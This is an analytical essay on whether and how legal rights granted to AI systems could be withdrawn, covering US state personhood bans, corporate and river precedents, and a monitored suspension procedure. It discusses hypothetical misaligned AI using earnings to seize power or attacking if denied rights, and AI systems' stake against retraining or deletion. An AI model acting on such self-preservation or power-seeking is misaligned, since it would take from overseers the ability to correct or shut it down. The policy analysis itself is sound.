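In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, reject legal personhood for current systems as "both unjustified and disastrous". They argue that today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would lack the kind of consciousness that personhood requires, partly because the leading systems increasingly work as swarms. They also oppose giving AI systems the legal status of corporations, and want humans to stay in control.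 In a summary of the paper, *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel predicts that companies and AI systems themselves will soon push for personhood.

Salib and Goldstein rely only on behaviour, so the argument about consciousness does not affect their case. The point about swarms does, because someone has to hold the property and answer for the contract, and it is unclear who that would be if a system ran as thousands of copies. They leave open how to count AI systems, but suggest that identical copies with the same goals could be treated as one actor.

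Other critics would withhold property rights until researchers can show that a system's values are safe. They fear that a misaligned AI would use its earnings to become powerful enough to take over. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, but argue that rights are still likely to lower the risk overall, because in their model a capable, misaligned AI without rights attacks anyway.

The disagreement is largely about that assumption. If conflict is almost certain without rights, delaying it by granting them is a gain. If developers could control such systems, or avoid building them until alignment improves, rights would give a dangerous system money and legal protection for little benefit. Salib and Goldstein assume the first situation in their payoffs but do not show that it holds. Assadi adds that waiting for alignment before granting rights may slow alignment down. A company that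 had to pay its AI wages could recover its training costs only if the AI chose to hand the money over, so the company would have a commercial reason to make the AI well disposed.

Aguirre discussed the subject on a podcast of 2 December 2026, which the institute titled *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*. The title expresses the opposite of the fear that Salib and Goldstein attribute to AI systems, that humans would take the rights back too easily. Each fear could be justified at a different time. While AI systems are weak, humans could cancel their rights at little risk, so the systems would have good reason to doubt that the rights would last. Once AI systems owned much of the economy, their rights would be easier to believe in, because it might then be too risky for humans to cancel them.

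## How a legal right held by an AI system could be withdrawn

Alexander, Simon and Pinard found in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) that courts and legislatures have treated AI systems as objects without rights wherever they have ruled on the matter. The nearest thing to an exception is Saudi Arabia's 2017 announcement that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen. The government never released supporting documents, and Liebman, in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), thinks the announcement was probably a publicity stunt.

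Nobody has taken a legal right away from an AI system. But governments and courts have granted rights to corporations, rivers and a lake, and later cancelled or weakened some of those rights.

### State laws against AI personhood

Legal personhood is the ability to hold legal rights or duties, as humans and corporations do. Four US states have passed laws that deny it to AI systems.

| State | Year | What the law does |
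|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Defines "person" for the state code |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood in AI and several other categories, from land to weather |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" in the state code |

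AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes all four state laws as bans, but only Idaho and Utah forbid personhood outright. Liebman reports that North Dakota's legislature removed a prohibition from its bill and passed a general definition instead. Tennessee's law is also a definition, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. A later legislature could, for example, let AI systems sign contracts without repealing either definition.

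Tennessee's law took its final form on 28 April 2026, after votes of 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate. Its sponsors cited robots appointed as chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office when they announced the bill in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but it had not become law by September. A Democratic legislator in Kentucky proposed another that month, as James reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026). An Ohio bill would declare that no AI system is conscious, but Trau reported in November, in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026), that legislators there were unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline.

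The earliest of these laws had little to do with AI. Idaho's sponsor wanted to stop campaigners from using personhood to block the use of natural resources. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals", which include humans, and to "inanimate objects", which arguably include corporations. A second draft added "nonhuman" and exempted corporations. In Utah, campaigners for the Great Salt Lake opposed the bill because they thought personhood might help them get water to the lake, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*.

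Such laws are ordinary statutes, and a later legislature could repeal them by a simple majority. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) overstates their force when it argues that they close the question permanently because none has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), an animal rights group, similarly argues in a lawsuit against Utah's law that the statute unlawfully binds the courts and all future legislatures. The case was still pending in June 2026.

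The laws mainly affect American judges, who can develop some areas of law without a statute. This effect may be small, because judges have shown little interest in recognizing new kinds of legal person. In January 2025 Colorado's Supreme Court rejected a petition on behalf of five zoo elephants. The court noted that every such petition by the Nonhuman Rights Project had failed, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado Supreme Court Concludes (Unsurprisingly) That Elephants Aren’t Persons*. AI systems are therefore more likely to get rights from a legislature, which could later repeal them.

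### Rights that a state creates and rights that it recognises

How easily a state may lawfully withdraw a right depends partly on what kind of person holds it. Alexander and colleagues distinguish fictional persons, such as corporations, from natural persons, such as human beings. The law creates a corporation as a person, but only recognises a human being, who exists anyway.

Alexander and Simon explain that a state can end a corporation's rights by dissolving it. A state can make it very hard for a human being to use their rights by refusing to register their birth, but international law does not let it decide that they are not a person. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 member states, guarantees everyone recognition as a person before the law.

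Salib and Goldstein propose private-law rights like those of corporations, which a state may cancel. Alexander and Simon accept that such rights may support trade, but they suspect that only rights a state may not cancel would reliably produce cooperation when an AI system's survival is at stake.

This is a fair account of current law, but natural persons have not always been as secure as it implies. In 1890, Mississippi kept Black men from using their right to vote without denying that they were persons. The distinction is also harder to apply to AI. Anyone can tell that a newborn child is human, whereas an AI system might have to meet disputed criteria such as sentience. In a survey of 582 AI researchers cited by The Regulatory Review, the median respondent saw a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. With opinion so divided, a government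 that wanted to end a system's rights could announce that the system had never qualified, and claim to be correcting a mistake rather than withdrawing a right.

### Five routes

| Route | Who could use it | How fast | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the statute | A legislature | Days to months | A public vote, and perhaps compensation |
| Reinterpretation | A court | Often years, but a temporary stay can take weeks | Judges need a case and must give reasons |
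| Conditions that most systems fail | A legislature or agency | Months | Low, because they can pass as safety rules |
| Refusal to enforce | Prosecutors, agencies and courts | At once | Very low, and hard to prove |
| Physical control | Whoever runs the hardware | Minutes | Lost income, and perhaps a later penalty |

Repeal is the most visible of these and among the slower ones.

### Repeal and the corporate charter

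Corporations once had strong protection against repeal. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature rewrote the charter that the British Crown had granted Dartmouth College in 1769. The changes enlarged the board from 12 trustees to 21 and let the state's governor and council appoint the new ones. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court ruled that the charter was a contract, and that the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts.

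Justice Joseph Story pointed out in a separate opinion that a legislature could reserve the power to change a charter when it granted one. States began to do so, first in individual charters and then through general laws and constitutional clauses that covered every new corporation. They stopped promising to leave charters unchanged because the Court had made such promises hard to break. A legislature that gave AI systems rights would probably reserve a similar power to change them.

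Even a charter without such a clause gave limited protection. In 1867, Mississippi granted a company the right to run a lottery for 25 years, but it banned lotteries soon afterwards. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), reasoning that no legislature can bargain away its power to protect public health and morals. A state that wanted to shut down AI businesses after an accident could make the same argument. Congress would not need that argument, because the constitutional ban on impairing contracts applies only to states.

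In *Greenwood v. Freight Company* (1881), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts repeal the charter of a Boston freight railway but said that the property the company had already acquired still belonged to its shareholders. An AI system that was its own legal person would have no shareholders. If repealing its legal status ended its ability to own anything, its savings would have no owner, and the state or the system's developer would probably claim them.

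An AI system might instead use property that belongs to a company. AI Frontiers points out that state laws against AI personhood do not settle whether an AI system could run a company without being a legal person. Running the company would give the system some of the protection that companies have, but only while the human owners left it in charge.

### Two rivers and a lake in court

In March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand, a state in northern India, declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers to be legal persons so that officials could act against pollution on their behalf. The state government appealed, arguing that the rivers also flowed through other states and that nobody knew who would pay if a flood killed people and their families sued the river. India's Supreme Court stayed the ruling that July.

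The High Court had appointed guardians to defend the rivers, including the state's most senior civil servant and its chief lawyer. Both worked for the government that wanted to end the rivers' rights. Unlike the rivers, an AI system could argue its own case, if a court agreed to hear it.

Voters in Toledo, Ohio, approved the Lake Erie Bill of Rights in February 2019. Toxic algae in the lake had left the city without safe tap water for about three days in 2014. The measure gave the lake "irrevocable" rights to exist and flourish, and let any resident sue to protect them. A farm challenged it in federal court the next day. Ohio's legislature then barred ecosystems from bringing cases in the state's courts, and in February 2020 a federal judge struck down the whole measure because it was too vague.

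Toledo's grant was also weak because higher levels of government could override it. In 2020 Florida barred its local governments from giving legal rights to nature, in response to a campaign for two rivers in Orange County. Voters in Everett, Washington, gave rights to the Snohomish River in November 2024, and three months later a state legislator introduced a bill against personhood for nature and AI. A city or state that gave AI systems rights could expect similar opposition from higher levels of government.

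New Zealand's recognition of the Whanganui River as a legal person has lasted since 2017, although Parliament granted it through an ordinary law that a simple majority could repeal. The law settled a long-standing claim by Māori people for whom the river is sacred, so a government that repealed it would be breaking an agreement with people who can vote. AI systems' rights might also last longer if repealing them meant breaking a promise to a group of people.

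### Conditions that most systems would fail

Alexander and Simon list qualities that a state might require before recognising an AI system as a natural person. These include reasoning, autonomy, sentience, an identity that persists over time, a strong inclination to act morally, and the ability to keep promises. They do not insist on any one quality, but they have serious reasons for each. For instance, a court cannot hold a system to a contract unless it can tell which system signed it.

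But the same list could exclude almost every AI system. Today's language models run as many temporary copies on shared servers, so they would probably fail the identity test. Alexander and Simon suggest that a robot would be easier to certify if it held its own memory, did all its own thinking and could not be backed up. A law requiring these features would disqualify nearly all AI systems, even though it would apply equally to all of them.

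A legislature could also use the method of France's 1850 residence rule. It might require a system to have run on unchanged weights for three years, supposedly to show that its character was stable. If developers replaced or retrained their systems every year, no system would qualify.

Requiring sentience gives officials even more discretion, because scientists have no agreed test for it. An examiner who did not want to recognise a system could always reject its answers as unconvincing, as Southern registrars did with Black applicants who had to explain a passage of the constitution.

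The moral test creates a problem for the bargaining argument. Alexander and Simon say that a system nobody can align would probably not qualify as a natural person. Salib and Goldstein want to give rights to misaligned systems because those systems are the most likely to attack if they have none. Alexander and Simon suggest that systems refused personhood might become more hostile, and they propose to avoid building such systems.

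### Rights that nobody enforces

Black Southerners found that a right could remain in the Constitution while officials ignored it. An AI system could face the same problem. If deleting it were a crime, a prosecutor would still have to bring charges. If someone owed it money, a court would have to accept its claim and an official would have to collect the debt.

Judges can also reject a case without deciding whether the right exists. When the State of Utah (2025) asked the court to dismiss the suit over its personhood law, it argued first that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they were not entitled to bring the case, and then that they were asking the judges to make policy. An AI system's opponents could use both arguments, and a legislature that wanted to avoid publicly repealing the right could leave it to the courts to accept them.

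Officials risk very little by taking this route, because no vote takes place and a prosecutor with many cases can always say that others were more urgent.

### The owner's control and company promises

A developer that controls the hardware can in effect withdraw an AI system's right without a court or legislature, by cutting off the system's computing power, deleting its weights or retraining it to have different goals. French men who had lost the vote could get it back in 1851 because they were still alive. The law might punish a developer for deleting an AI system, but no court could restore the system once the last copy was gone.

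Retraining has no parallel in the history of the vote. An employer could threaten a worker into voting a certain way, but could not make him want to. A developer might be able to train an AI system to give up its rights willingly, and a court that relied on the system's consent would then see nothing wrong.

It would be hard to take away developers' power to confine AI systems, keep them under surveillance and change their goals, because developers also use these methods to make AI safe. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), Bradley and Saad describe the methods as mainstays of alignment work, but argue that they could seriously wrong any system that deserves moral consideration. A law that banned them to protect AI rights would also stop developers from correcting a dangerous system.

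Some developers have voluntarily limited their own powers. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly or used significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, though it did not promise to act on them. Alexander and Simon cite the promise to preserve weights as evidence that a company can afford to store systems instead of deleting them.

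Anthropic's promise to keep its old models in storage is weak as a commitment. No outside body is responsible for enforcing it, the models cannot sue, and Anthropic could change the policy by publishing a new one. A regulator might treat a broken promise as deception of the company's customers, but that would protect the customers rather than the models. The promise also ends if the company goes out of business, which is when creditors might want to stop paying for storage. Anthropic may well keep it anyway, because storage costs far less than training a model and breaking the promise would damage the company's reputation. The promise would be harder to keep if it required the company to keep every old model running.

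### An off-switch with a hearing

Alexander and Simon's proposal for an off-switch deals mainly with the state's use of this physical power. They assume that an AI system recognised as a natural person would have a right to continue existing and a lesser right to liberty, meaning the freedom to be active. Suspending a system without deleting it restricts only its liberty. Governments already restrict human liberty for public safety, for example through quarantine. The procedure would work roughly as follows:

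1. A specialised AI without legal personhood watches the others for published signs of danger. AI persons also agree to report dangerous changes in themselves.
2. If the signs appear, the monitoring system suspends the AI person at once and preserves it.
3. A board of humans and AI persons reviews the case. The suspended system cannot take part, so an agent it chose in advance argues for it.
4. The board restores the system or keeps it in storage. The system's agent can appeal, and the board reviews the case again at intervals. The government might have to justify each extension.
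5. If the system has already caused serious harm, a trial follows, with a higher standard of proof. The punishment could include permanent alteration or deletion.

Alexander and Simon's legal basis is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Under that case, courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone by weighing three things: what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and how strong the government's interest is. Suspending first and holding the hearing afterwards is easier to justify because the government has a very strong interest in preventing a catastrophe and a suspension can be reversed.

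They expect the most controversy over acting on predictions. American courts have sometimes allowed this for humans. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the state confine some sex offenders after their sentences because of what they might do next.

Alexander and Simon understate what a suspended system loses. They write that it does not "surrender future opportunities", but a system that supported itself by trade would lose its customers, and newer systems might do its work better by the time it ran again. Even with regular reviews, it could stay in storage for a long time. If each annual review gave it a 10% chance of release, it would have about a 35% chance of still being in storage after ten years. Alexander and Simon accept that a permanent suspension amounts to deletion, so they want the government to bear the burden of proof.

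The board's AI members are a valuable safeguard, because Coloured voters in the Cape had no comparable say in whether they stayed on the common roll. But a legislature could change the board's membership, as South Africa's government changed the Senate's. AI persons would be safer if courts held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which covers any "person", included them, though they would then depend on courts not to reverse that interpretation.

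### Should these rights be easy to withdraw?

There are good reasons to make AI rights easy for humans to withdraw. These rights are untested, and the first version of any law is likely to contain mistakes. AI Frontiers urges legislators to avoid decisions that are hard to reverse. It uses this argument to oppose banning AI personhood, but the argument applies at least as well to granting personhood.

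Mistakes could also grow quickly. A company could make millions of copies of one AI system, so a right that was harmless when ten systems held it might give the company enormous influence. If a law made AI persons rich, they could use their wealth to defend it.

Easy withdrawal may also make legislators more willing to grant rights. AI Frontiers suggests trying narrow forms of legal status on a small scale, and a trial needs a way to end. A right can support long-term cooperation even if the state could lawfully end it. U.S. states reserved the power to change or cancel corporate charters, yet investors kept putting large sums into American companies throughout the nineteenth century.

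The opposing case is that rights meant to secure an AI system's cooperation fail if the system expects to lose them, and the system has to consider every way that could happen. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five routes carries an independent 2% risk a year. The combined risk is then nearly 10% a year. After about four years, the cumulative risk passes one in three, the point at which obedience stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. Eliminating the risk of repeal would extend this to only about five years. Even that may be optimistic, because people who could no longer repeal the right might use another route instead.

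Investors in nineteenth-century companies were also much better protected than an AI system would be. They could vote, lobby legislators and keep their property if the state cancelled the charter. Their confidence came partly from these other protections, so it is poor evidence that a revocable right would be enough on its own.

Easy withdrawal could harm humans too. People who had lent money to an AI system or worked for it might be unable to collect what it owed them if it stopped being a legal person.

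The Regulatory Review suggests a ten-year expiry date for laws against AI personhood, so that legislators would have to reconsider them. An expiry date would be riskier in a law that granted rights, because cooperation can break down when both sides know which round of trade will be the last.

It would be better if the law allowed fast suspension of an AI system but required a slow, public procedure for deleting it or confiscating its property. In an emergency, humans need to stop a system quickly, but they rarely need to delete it or take its property in a hurry, because a suspended system can do no further harm. An owner could still delete the weights in minutes, so an independent body would have to hold a copy. That copy would also give thieves another place to steal a dangerous system from.
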